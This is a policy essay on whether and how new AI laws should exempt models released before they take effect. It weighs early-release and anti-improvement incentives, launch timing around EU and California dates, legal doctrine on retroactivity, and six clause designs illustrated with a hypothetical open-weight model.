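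The company may hold back a change that would be allowed, because it can't be sure how a regulator will classify the change. With these made-up numbers, it would leave Shortlist unchanged if it thought the chance of losing the exemption was more than one in three. That risk is greatest for a fix that requires a different model, even if the current one is easy to manipulate.

The best evidence comes from old coal-fired power plants in the United States that were exempt from strict emission limits until their owners modified them. Lawmakers expected these plants to close after about thirty years, but more than 40% of the coal boilers running in 1977 were still running in 2018 (Bialek, Gregory and colleagues, 2022, *Still your grandfather's boiler*).

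The boilers' age alone doesn't prove that the exemption kept them open. *Still Your Grandfather's Boiler* (Bialek-Gregory, Gregory and colleagues, 2025) therefore compared exempt boilers with regulated ones, controlling for their characteristics and for other state and federal pollution rules. The published version found that the exemption cut a boiler's chance of retiring in a given year by 2.4 percentage points, or 60%, and that exempt boilers ran for about 1,150 more hours a year. It put the resulting harm at up to $2.5 billion a year, whereas the 2022 version had put it at up to $65 billion. Because the estimate changed so much, the dollar figure deserves much less confidence than the finding that exempt boilers stayed open longer.

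Owners also invested less in exempt plants when they feared losing the exemption. In the late 1990s the EPA became stricter about what counted as a major modification, and in 1999 the government sued seven utility companies. *Enforcement of vintage differentiated regulations* (Bushnell and Wolfram, 2012) found that the stricter enforcement reduced capital investment at the plants at risk, but found no discernible effect on emissions or on other inputs. An earlier draft, *The Economic Effects of Vintage Differentiated Regulations* (Bushnell and Wolfram, 2006), explains that the control group was plants that already had the most expensive pollution controls, because they had little to fear from losing the exemption.

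An exemption can discourage improvements. In 2000, the utility Detroit Edison wanted to replace failing turbine blades with a more reliable design that would use less fuel. An EPA official ruled that this was a major modification, which would have subjected the plant to new requirements. The company avoided them by agreeing not to run the plant harder than before, and so gave up some of the benefit of the new blades.

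Power plants are an imperfect parallel for AI products. An old plant's electricity is as good as a new one's, but customers notice when a hiring tool falls behind its competitors. Products built on downloaded weights are more like power plants than products built on hosted models are, because suppliers will retire hosted models long before they are decades old.

There is no evidence yet on whether companies will hold back improvements to high-risk AI systems, because the first rules for those systems don't start until December 2027. The problem shouldn't arise for the EU's legacy general-purpose models, because their original developers can update them without losing the extra time to comply. California's requirement to report on substantially modified models is a weak deterrent to improving them, because a report costs less than a new turbine or a conformity assessment.

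### Launches around the EU's cut-off date

If developers had hurried to beat the EU's date, there should have been many launches in July 2025 and fewer in August. The table lists some of the best-known launches in equal periods before and after both the EU's date and 1 January 2026, when California's SB 53 took effect. Several versions of the same model count as one launch.

| Period | Before the date | From the date onwards |
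|---|---|---|
| 30 days on each side of 2 August 2025 | Grok 4, Kimi K2, Qwen3 updates, GLM-4.5, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | GPT-OSS, Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.1 |
| 64 days on each side of 1 January 2026 | GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.3-Codex, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 |

Five launches came before the EU's date and four after it, and four came on each side of California's. Neither row shows a rush, but the numbers are very small and depend on the counting method. Alibaba released several Qwen3 models in late July 2025, and counting each version separately would make July look much busier. Willison (2025) listed that month's Chinese open-weight releases and had to add another after first posting the list. In the second row, shortening the periods from 64 to 60 days would exclude GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released on 5 March, and leave four launches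 before the date and three after.

A full count would need a public database such as Epoch AI's *AI Models*, which covers more than 3,500 models and labels those trained with more than 10²³ FLOP, the threshold in the Commission's rule of thumb for general-purpose models. But Epoch AI can class a model as notable because it is widely cited or has more than a million monthly users, and older models have had longer to reach those numbers. The compute estimates can also be off by a factor of three, or thirty for the least certain, so some models near the threshold may be mislabeled.

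Even a perfect count would show only when developers launched their models, not when they had planned to. It also couldn't separate the law's effect from that of a rival's launch or a summer conference. A better test would compare general-purpose models with models outside the rules, such as those that only transcribe speech. Another would compare planned and actual launch dates, but only the developers have most of those plans.

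The individual launches are more informative than the totals. OpenAI released GPT-5 five days after the EU's cut-off date. Shortly before that date, the newsletter vasugpt had argued that Google and OpenAI were "desperate" to release what they could in time, and that OpenAI would very likely launch GPT-5 within a couple of days.

GPT-OSS is the best evidence that developers didn't rush to release models before the cut-off. OpenAI had planned to release it in mid-July, before the cut-off, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed the launch and said the company needed time for more safety tests. Willison wondered whether OpenAI also wanted the model to be clearly better than the new Chinese ones. Either way, OpenAI released it after the cut-off so that it would be better or safer.

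Google may have had no need to rush out Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, although its release on 1 August, one day before the cut-off, looks the most suspicious of the launches. Google had already released Gemini 2.5 Pro in June. If Deep Think came from the same pre-training run, it would have had the same extra time to comply even if it had launched in September.

Competition explains the busy summer at least as well as the law does. *AI breakthroughs spur race for superintelligence* (2025) describes a year in which xAI launched Grok 3 in February and Grok 4 in July, while OpenAI launched o3 in April and GPT-5 in August. The Chinese developers were also competing with each other. A company facing this competition already has a strong reason to launch as soon as it can, so a legal deadline adds little incentive.

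OpenAI and Anthropic may also have missed the date because doing so had such minor consequences. They faced no fines for another year, and they could argue that a new release was a later version of a legacy model. Nobody could be sure the date would stay the same, since Simmons & Simmons was still discussing a possible postponement in July. The launches of August 2025 therefore don't prove that developers would ignore a cut-off date that had immediate and expensive consequences.

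### The rush before enforcement in July 2026

Another burst of launches came in July 2026, just before the Commission could start fining providers. In *July 2026 AI Releases*, Sankrityayan (2026) calls that month the busiest so far for frontier models, with major releases from four large developers and first models from two newcomers.

Launching before enforcement began gained developers almost nothing, because the Commission could fine the provider of a July model in August if it was still breaking the rules. Launches can therefore cluster before a legal date for other reasons, and the same may be true of July 2025.

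xAI launched Grok 4.5 on 8 July 2026 and promoted it as a faster and cheaper rival to Anthropic's Opus models, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) has the same date. The company probably would not have had the summary ready on launch day if it had been rushing to release the model before it had to do the paperwork.

Developers reacted to the enforcement date most clearly in their documents. OpenAI, for example, finished its overdue GPT-5.2 summary just before fines became possible. One would expect this kind of late compliance from the last row of Larkfield's table.

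### Holding models back from the EU

A developer can also respond to a new rule by delaying its launch in the EU or not launching there. It will do so if complying, or complying in time for a worldwide launch, costs more than it expects to earn in the EU in the meantime.

Grok 4.5 reached the EU six days late, on 14 July 2026 according to the company's summary. Users in Europe asked why they couldn't find it on the forum of Cursor, the coding tool whose maker helped to train the model. A reply in *Grok 4.5 Not showing in Models on 3.10.20* (2026) attributed the delay to the AI Act's notification requirements. A provider that notifies the Commission doesn't have to wait for its approval, so the company probably chose to wait until its paperwork was ready. The delay was short, but this is a rare case in which somebody close to a launch named the AI Act as the reason for its timing, and the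 launch was made later rather than earlier.

Longer delays have had other causes. In 2024 Meta said it would keep a multimodal Llama model (one that handles images as well as text) out of the EU because of "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment" (quoted in Aussiedlerbote, *Meta Is Keeping Its Next Big AI Update Out of the EU*). Apple delayed its AI features there that year and blamed the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2024) found the link between that law and the delay unclear. Both announcements came before the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models applied.

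GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* (2026) found that delays and non-releases generally fell over time, and that no developer delayed or withheld a publicly released model from the EU or the UK in the first five months of 2026. Some models went only to selected organisations, which is a different kind of restriction. The study suggests that companies have become better at compliance and more eager to sell widely, and that regulators have clarified how data protection law applies to language models. If the AI Act had been driving many models away, delays would probably have increased after August 2025, although developers couldn't be fined until after the period studied.

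Developers had a small reason to include the EU in a worldwide launch before the August 2025 cut-off, because a model held back from the EU past that date would not get the extra time to comply. If a model wasn't ready by then, keeping it out of the EU was one of the few ways left to avoid or postpone the duties.

### Which future dates could cause a rush

Developers have little reason to rush out a model before New York's and Illinois's frontier laws take effect on 1 January 2027, because California already requires nearly the same report. If many models launch in December 2026, competition is a more likely explanation than either law.

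California's January 2026 start date gave developers slightly more reason to release early, because no other state required a report yet. But large developers were already publishing model cards, so releasing before the date would have spared them little work.

The incentive to release early will be much stronger before 2 December 2027, when the EU's high-risk rules start for sensitive uses such as recruitment. A private-sector system in use before that date is permanently exempt if it stays unchanged, and business software can remain in use for years. In Larkfield's table, this is the case in which an early launch saved $15 million. A company with a half-finished hiring tool in November 2027 would need only one employer to start using it to qualify. Major improvements would then end the exemption, so a very rough product would be a poor candidate for early release.

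Companies may hesitate to rely on that date, though, because the Omnibus postponed the previous one at the last minute. Any company that rushed out a high-risk system in the summer of 2026 to qualify for the exemption in fact had at least sixteen more months to do so. A company that expects another postponement has less reason to hurry in 2027, but if the date holds and the company misses it, its system will have to meet the high-risk rules before the first sale.

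## Whether existing models should be exempt, and how to write the clause

Exempting existing models encourages developers to release models early and discourages them from improving existing products. An exemption may still be worthwhile if it does enough good. Shavell, a Harvard legal economist, thinks exemptions are often sensible, while his colleague Kaplow thinks they usually spare people the cost of a change they should have planned for. Both wrote mainly about subjects such as factories, taxes and land, and some of their assumptions don't hold for AI models, especially open-weight ones.

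### Reliance on the old law

When Congress tightened US air-pollution rules in 1977, it exempted existing plants. According to Hsu (2006), the reasoning was that a sudden change would frustrate owners' expectations and discourage investment. An AI developer can make the same complaint if it spent $50 million on a model that it could lawfully release, and would have built the model differently or not at all under the new law.

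Kaplow calls this argument circular. People expect an exemption for existing investments only if governments normally grant one, so their expectations can't show whether governments should. He adds that everyone knows laws change. This is hard to deny for recent AI models. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, so a developer that released a model in 2025 had years of warning. The point is less convincing for a university group that posted a language model in 2019.

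The worry about investment remains, even if the argument from expectations is circular. Shavell agrees that companies will do less of a risky activity if they fear stricter standards later, but he thinks this is usually good. A company that meets a safety standard doesn't pay for the harm that still occurs, so it already tends to do too much of the activity.

That argument works fairly well for a hosted model, whose developer charges for access, but less well for open weights, because the developer gives away most of the benefit too. If a free model saves thousands of small companies money, fear of later duties could lead to too few releases rather than too many. Whether the benefit outweighs the harm depends on what the model can do, which is hard to judge from its release date.

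Developers have a much better claim to an exemption if the government asked for the investment. Logue (1996), in *Tax Transitions, Opportunistic Retroactivity*, argues against Kaplow that when Congress creates a tax break to draw investment into something useful, it should guarantee the break to everyone who responds. A government that had paid a company to publish its weights would be in a similar position. Few developers can say the government asked them to invest, and allowing a release isn't the same as asking for it.

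### Duties that nobody can meet afterwards

A developer can't run a pre-release test on a model it has already released, or produce records it never kept. This justifies excusing it only from those duties. A developer with no records from 2022 can still test its model now and report future incidents.

Excusing missing records gives developers that expect the excuse less reason to keep any. Legislators can reduce this problem by making developers publish what is missing and why, and by excusing only gaps from before the duty was foreseeable. Careful developers will still do more paperwork than careless ones, which is unfair but probably tolerable.

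The developer of a hosted model can comply with almost any new duty, because it controls every answer the model gives. A developer that has released open weights can comply with fewer, but only because it chose to publish them. It seems fair to hold that choice against a developer that knew the duty was coming, but harsh if the developer didn't know.

### When changing an old model is worth the cost

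Building a safeguard in at the start often costs less than adding it later. Hsu reports that this was the other reason for exempting old power plants, and Shavell turns the idea into a calculation.

Suppose a company already has a safety device that leaves a 7% chance of an accident, and the accident would cause $700,000 of harm. The expected harm is $49,000. A better device costs $20,000 and lowers the chance to 5%. If the company buys it, the expected harm falls to $35,000, but adding the price brings the total cost to $55,000. The company should keep its old device, though a newcomer with no device should buy the better one.

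The answer changes if the harm from an accident rises to $900,000. Keeping the old device then means an expected harm of $63,000. A device that costs $22,000 and lowers the chance of an accident to 4% brings the total to $58,000, so the company should switch. If removing the old device costs another $8,000, the total rises to $66,000 and the company should keep the old one.

This reasoning applies only to precautions that last. Shavell sees no case for exempting anyone from recurring effort, such as inspecting a tank for leaks, because last year's inspections don't affect the cost of this year's. Many AI duties also recur, such as watching for misuse and reporting incidents, and they cost about the same for an old model as for a new one. The lasting precautions, such as leaving dangerous material out of the training data, are mostly built into the weights. Changing them can mean retraining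 the model, and an exemption from that might make sense.

Most legacy models also date from a time when no law required precautions. Installing a scrubber in a factory that never had one brings the full reduction in smoke, so Shavell would exempt the factory only if installation were very expensive. A developer that never tested its model for dangerous capabilities is in the same position. Its first test could reveal a lot, and testing an old model is no harder than testing a new one.

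Retraining a model costs the same whether or not its weights are public, but if they are, only people who download the new version benefit. Shavell's calculation therefore favours a retraining exemption in more cases for open-weight models than for hosted ones, even though open-weight releases are the hardest to correct. This is a good reason to concentrate strict duties before release, when they still work. The argument for exempting developers from retraining doesn't excuse them from testing the model and warning people about it.

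A regulator would have to estimate these costs for thousands of models. Shavell accepts that the regulator will often have to use averages, and will therefore exempt some companies that could have complied cheaply and burden others that couldn't.

### Users who would lose a model

If complying with a new law is too expensive, a developer may withdraw its model, and users may have spent a year fitting their work around it. But developers of hosted models regularly withdraw them anyway, usually with some months' notice. Users mainly need enough warning to switch, which a compliance delay can give them. A company that has to recertify a medical device might need two or three years, while DoorDash thought six months would be enough for even its most deeply embedded models. The time needed for recertification is a reason for a longer delay in medicine, but not for a permanent exemption.

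Users who have downloaded a model's weights keep their copies if the law binds only the developer, so they risk losing the model only if the law also binds hosts or users. The argument that new rules would suddenly take models away from users is therefore strongest against the rules that would have the most effect on public weights.

Governments can also pay people to switch, as Congress did with Huawei's network equipment. Kaplow prefers compensation to exemption because it at least takes the harmful product off the market. Paying people to give up open weights would be a poor use of money, since nobody could check that they had deleted their copies.

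### Risk and the release date

The simplest argument against exemption is that a model's release date doesn't change how dangerous it is. American towns already apply this reasoning in their building rules. Shavell explains that they usually exempt existing houses from new rules on distance from the road, but often not from health and safety rules. The owner of an old house may have to stop using a septic tank and pay to connect to a new sewer. Moving a house costs tens of thousands of dollars and mostly improves the view, whereas a safety fence is cheap and may prevent a death.

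Older models tend to be less capable, so supporters of exemption can reply that age is a rough guide to danger. But an age-based exemption also spares models released the week before the cut-off, which are about as capable as the first models the law covers. Legislators who want to exempt weak models can do so directly with a threshold for capability or training compute.

The length of an exemption also matters. Shavell criticises the unlimited exemption for old power plants because they become more expensive to maintain while pollution controls improve. He accepts an unlimited exemption for houses, since moving one never gets much cheaper. A hosted model is more like the power plant, because the developer pays to run it every day and better replacements keep becoming available.

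Downloaded weights are more like the house, because the files don't wear out and other people's copies never become easier to change. But Shavell can accept the exemption for houses partly because little is at stake, and much more is at stake with a model that can help someone make a virus.

### Advantages for incumbents

An exemption can leave a company better off than if the law had never changed. Kaplow gives the example of a product ban that applies only to new manufacturers. Existing manufacturers can keep selling the product without facing new competitors.

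This helps explain why such clauses are popular. According to Grist's *Moving beyond vintage differentiated regulation*, existing firms want to make it expensive for rivals to build new factories, and legislators can protect their constituents by putting most of the burden on factories not yet built. Harvey's *Legal Experts Debate “Grandfathering” in Clean Air Act* (2016) reports that the law professor Richard Revesz called exemption partly a way to win existing companies' support. Even Shavell, who defends exemptions, suspects that companies' self-interest has produced too many.

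Nash and Revesz (2007), in *Grandfathering and Environmental Regulation*, examine New Source Review, the US programme that contains the exemption for old coal plants. Letting owners modernise exempt plants freely gives them more reason to keep the plants running, but ending the exemption when they modernise discourages some useful improvements. Nash and Revesz conclude that exemptions without significant limits create bad incentives and that fairness doesn't justify them either. Huber adds that in extreme cases, pollution could end up higher than if the government had done nothing.

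This argument holds only if an old product can compete with new ones for a long time. Some business software can, particularly if it runs on downloaded weights, but most hosted models can't because their developers retire them within a few years. The argument also assumes that only the owner benefits from the exemption. Anyone, including a start-up, can build on an exempt open-weight model, so exempting it protects the original developer much less. A start-up that wants to train its own model is still at a disadvantage.

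One argument for favouring incumbents is that the law might not pass otherwise. Kaplow objects that such deals can win over opponents of a bad law as easily as opponents of a good one. He also argues that companies have more reason to lobby for favourable rules if they expect protection whenever those rules end.

### The incentive to prepare

Kaplow's *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions* (1986) treats a change in the law as a business risk like any other. Adler's *Legal Transitions* reduces the argument against relief to two points: relief weakens people's incentive to anticipate a good law, and insurance markets normally handle the remaining risk better than governments do.

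In his later restatement, Kaplow compares legal change to floods. If the government pays for flood damage, people build too much on flood plains, because they keep the profits in dry years but bear only part of the losses from floods. Similarly, a developer that expects an exemption has less reason to keep records, test early or leave dangerous material out of its training data.

Kaplow thinks it can even be efficient to apply a rule retroactively if the hazard was there all along, because producers who expect this will be careful from the start. If the hazard comes from a later change in the world, the rule should apply only from then on. AI models can pose both kinds of hazard. A model that could already explain how to make a nerve agent when it was released was dangerous from the start. If a model became dangerous only when other people built new tools around it, the hazard is closer to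 the second kind.

Shavell replies that the incentive argument fails where the law already dictated the precautions. The factory had to install the scrubber that regulators chose, so expecting an exemption couldn't have led it to install a worse one. This is their central disagreement, and Kaplow has the better argument for today's legacy models. In 2023 hardly any law specified how to test a model, so developers chose for themselves, and the prospect of an exemption could influence that choice. Shavell's reply will be stronger for a model that meets every rule in 2028 and then faces stricter ones in 2032.

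But Kaplow also assumes that the new law is a good one and that the developer can bear the risk. If the law is pointless, exempting old models from it limits the damage. Kaplow thinks large companies with many shareholders can bear the risk, and this is surely true of Google. A hobbyist who posts weights can't spread the risk among shareholders and would probably struggle to buy insurance against it.

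The incentive also differs for open weights, because the developer makes its most important decision once, when it publishes them. A developer that expects liability for every copy may test the model thoroughly or may not publish it at all, and legislators can't be sure which. Adler, who shares Kaplow's focus on people's welfare, admits that he doesn't know how to weigh the fines some would pay under a retroactive rule against the injuries others would avoid.

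### What the courts allow

Courts in the EU and the United States generally let legislators put new duties on the continued supply of an old model, but they are much less willing to allow punishment for a release that was lawful at the time.

In *Racke* (1979), the EU's Court of Justice held that a measure may take effect before its publication only in exceptional cases, when its purpose requires it and people's legitimate expectations are respected. But new rules normally apply immediately to the future effects of situations that arose under the old ones. The Court said in *Delacre* (1990) that traders can't count on existing rules to stay the same when EU institutions have discretion to change them. A developer would therefore have little chance of getting a duty to test a model it still offers struck down just because the model predates the duty.

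A developer has a better case if the authorities encouraged it to act and then penalised it for doing so. In *Mulder* (1988), a Dutch farmer accepted a European payment to stop selling milk for five years. He then couldn't get a production quota, because quotas were based on sales from a period when he had sold none. The Court ruled in his favour. The case resembles Logue's tax breaks, and few AI developers could make the same claim.

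The US Constitution forbids retroactive criminal punishment. For civil duties, *Landgraf* creates only a presumption against retroactivity, which Congress can override. The Supreme Court warned in that case that "settled expectations should not be lightly disrupted" (quoted in Shavell), but in *Usery v. Turner Elkhorn Mining* (1976) it had already upheld a law that made coal companies pay benefits to sick miners who had left their jobs before the law passed.

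The distinction is easy to apply to a hosted model. For open weights there are three situations:

- If the download page is still up, a duty to test the model or correct the download concerns continuing supply.
- If the developer took the page down before the law applied, a fine for the original upload would punish a completed act. EU courts would probably reject it, and US courts would require clear words from Congress.
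- A duty to warn people about copies still in circulation falls in between. The closest American precedent is the 1980 Superfund law, under which companies can owe the cost of cleaning up waste they dumped before it passed. Published weights, like buried waste, can do harm long after the original act.

### Six ways to write the clause

**A fixed end date** gives everyone the same notice and avoids arguments about what counts as a change. But it rewards early release, especially of short-lived models. Kaplow thinks applying part of a rule immediately is often better than delaying all of it. Applying 90% of a rule usually loses less than 10% of the benefit, because legislators can leave out the requirements that achieve least, while a delay suspends the most useful ones too.

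Exemptions for whoever gets there first encourage a race, as Nash (2009) explains in *Allocation and Uncertainty*. Setting the cut-off before the bill was announced removes most of the reward for rushing, because nobody can race to a date that has already passed. It is also fair to developers who released later, but only if the announced bill already contained the duty in question, so that they had notice of it. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no separate duties for general-purpose models, so developers would have had no warning of those duties under a 2021 cut-off.

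Governments could prepare even earlier. Serkin and Vandenbergh (2018) ask what governments can do years or decades before a change in the law to weaken later complaints about fairness. A legislature could announce now, for example, that models released from today on will get no exemption from future safety rules.

**Partial duties for old models** would require what is still possible, such as testing, documentation and incident reports, but not retraining. This handles impossible duties better than a full exemption does. Developers could still gain by releasing early, but they would save only the cost of the omitted duties. For models with public weights, test results would at least show users and hosts what they have.

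**Duties on companies** make a model's release date much less important. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose regulating large developers instead of particular models or uses. Their sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on developing broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They argue that compute thresholds miss small but capable models, such as OpenAI's o1-mini, and that legislators can track a few large companies more easily than fast-changing technology.

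Releasing a model early wouldn't exempt a company from these duties, and small developers would avoid the paperwork. But the proposal works less well for models with public weights. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI companies to banks, where a mistake can make a safe product risky overnight, rather than to drug makers, who usually can't make a drug riskier after shipping it. The bank comparison fits hosted models, but published weights are more like a shipped drug. A small company could also publish a dangerous model without ever reaching the spending threshold.

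**A capability trigger** covers any model that testing shows can do something dangerous, such as help make biological weapons. It follows the risk more closely than a date does and treats old and new models alike. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that experts still disagree about which properties are dangerous, that these properties may appear during training when they are hard to measure, and that developers would have a reason not to look for them.

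The first objection applies to every model, but the other two are weaker for legacy models. Training is over, so a tester can examine the finished model. If the weights are public, regulators and researchers can run the test themselves, so the developer gains little by not testing.

**Duties on hosts or users** are the only option here that can directly affect copies outside the developer's control. They also reduce the advantage of releasing a model early, because a host would have to refuse an untested model whatever its release date. They are less fair, since they burden people who didn't build the model and may not be able to assess it. A public register of test results would help them assess it, but the duties still wouldn't reach private copies.

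### One open-weight model under all six

Suppose a legislature publishes an AI bill on 1 October 2027, and the law takes effect on 1 June 2028. The law requires developers to test a model for dangerous capabilities before release, publish a safety report, and train the model to refuse help with biological weapons. Larkfield, a company that spends $400 million a year on AI development, posts the weights of a new model, Wren, on 1 May 2028. People download 50,000 copies that month, and the download page stays up.

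| Clause | What Larkfield owes on 1 June 2028 | What it gained by releasing in May | Effect on the 50,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-year delay | Nothing until June 2030 | Two years without duties, and no pre-release test | None |
| Cut-off on 1 October 2027 | Tests, a report and a corrected download | No pre-release test | None |
| Partial duties | Tests and a report | No retraining or pre-release test | None, but users learn the risks |
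| Company duties above $1 billion | Nothing | Nothing, since it would owe nothing in June either | None |
| Capability trigger | Everything still possible, if Wren proves dangerous | No pre-release test | None, unless hosts must also act |
| Duties on hosts and users | Nothing itself, but hosts must drop Wren if nobody has tested it | Very little | Hosts and businesses may have to stop using theirs |

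The two-year delay seems too generous to Larkfield, which had seven months' notice. The capability trigger is fairer, but could be hard on a developer whose model fails a test that didn't exist when it was released. The company clause does nothing about Wren, however dangerous it is. If Larkfield spent $1.2 billion a year, the clause would require it to include Wren in its risk management, but that wouldn't change the copies people had already downloaded.

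Even with the October cut-off, Larkfield keeps some of the advantage of releasing in May. Wren counts as a new model, so Larkfield must now test it and correct the download. But no pre-release duty was in force in May, so punishing Larkfield for skipping the test would be retroactive. This would hardly matter for a hosted model, which the company could fix in June, but Wren's weights are open and 50,000 people already have the version without the safeguard.

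### A combined clause

Since each option has a different weakness, legislators would probably do better to combine several of them. A clause might read:

1. A model is an "existing model" for a duty in this law if its developer released it before a published draft first contained that duty.
2. From the day this law applies, a developer that still offers an existing model must test it with its safeguards removed, publish the results and report serious incidents.
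3. The developer need not retrain an existing model for two years, or until it trains the model further for any reason other than fixing a safety fault, whichever comes first.
4. A developer that lacks a record from before the duty first appeared in a published draft must publish what is missing and why.
5. If a model has a capability on the regulator's list, the regulator may order developers, hosts and cloud companies to stop offering it, whatever its release date.
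6. Releasing a model before this law applied does not in itself breach this law.

The exception for safety fixes responds to Nash and Revesz's worry about discouraging improvements. Developers will be tempted to describe ordinary upgrades as safety fixes, so the regulator would need the power to check. The testing duty might be too much for a hobbyist, but a compute threshold could exclude the smallest models. Company-wide duties, such as securing unreleased weights, fit better in a separate part of the law because they don't depend on any model's date.

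Under this clause, Wren isn't an existing model, so Larkfield must meet every duty that can still be met on 1 June. The copies from May remain as they are. To prevent another release like Wren, legislators would have to shorten the time between passing the law and applying its pre-release duties, because anyone can lawfully publish weights without meeting those duties until they apply.
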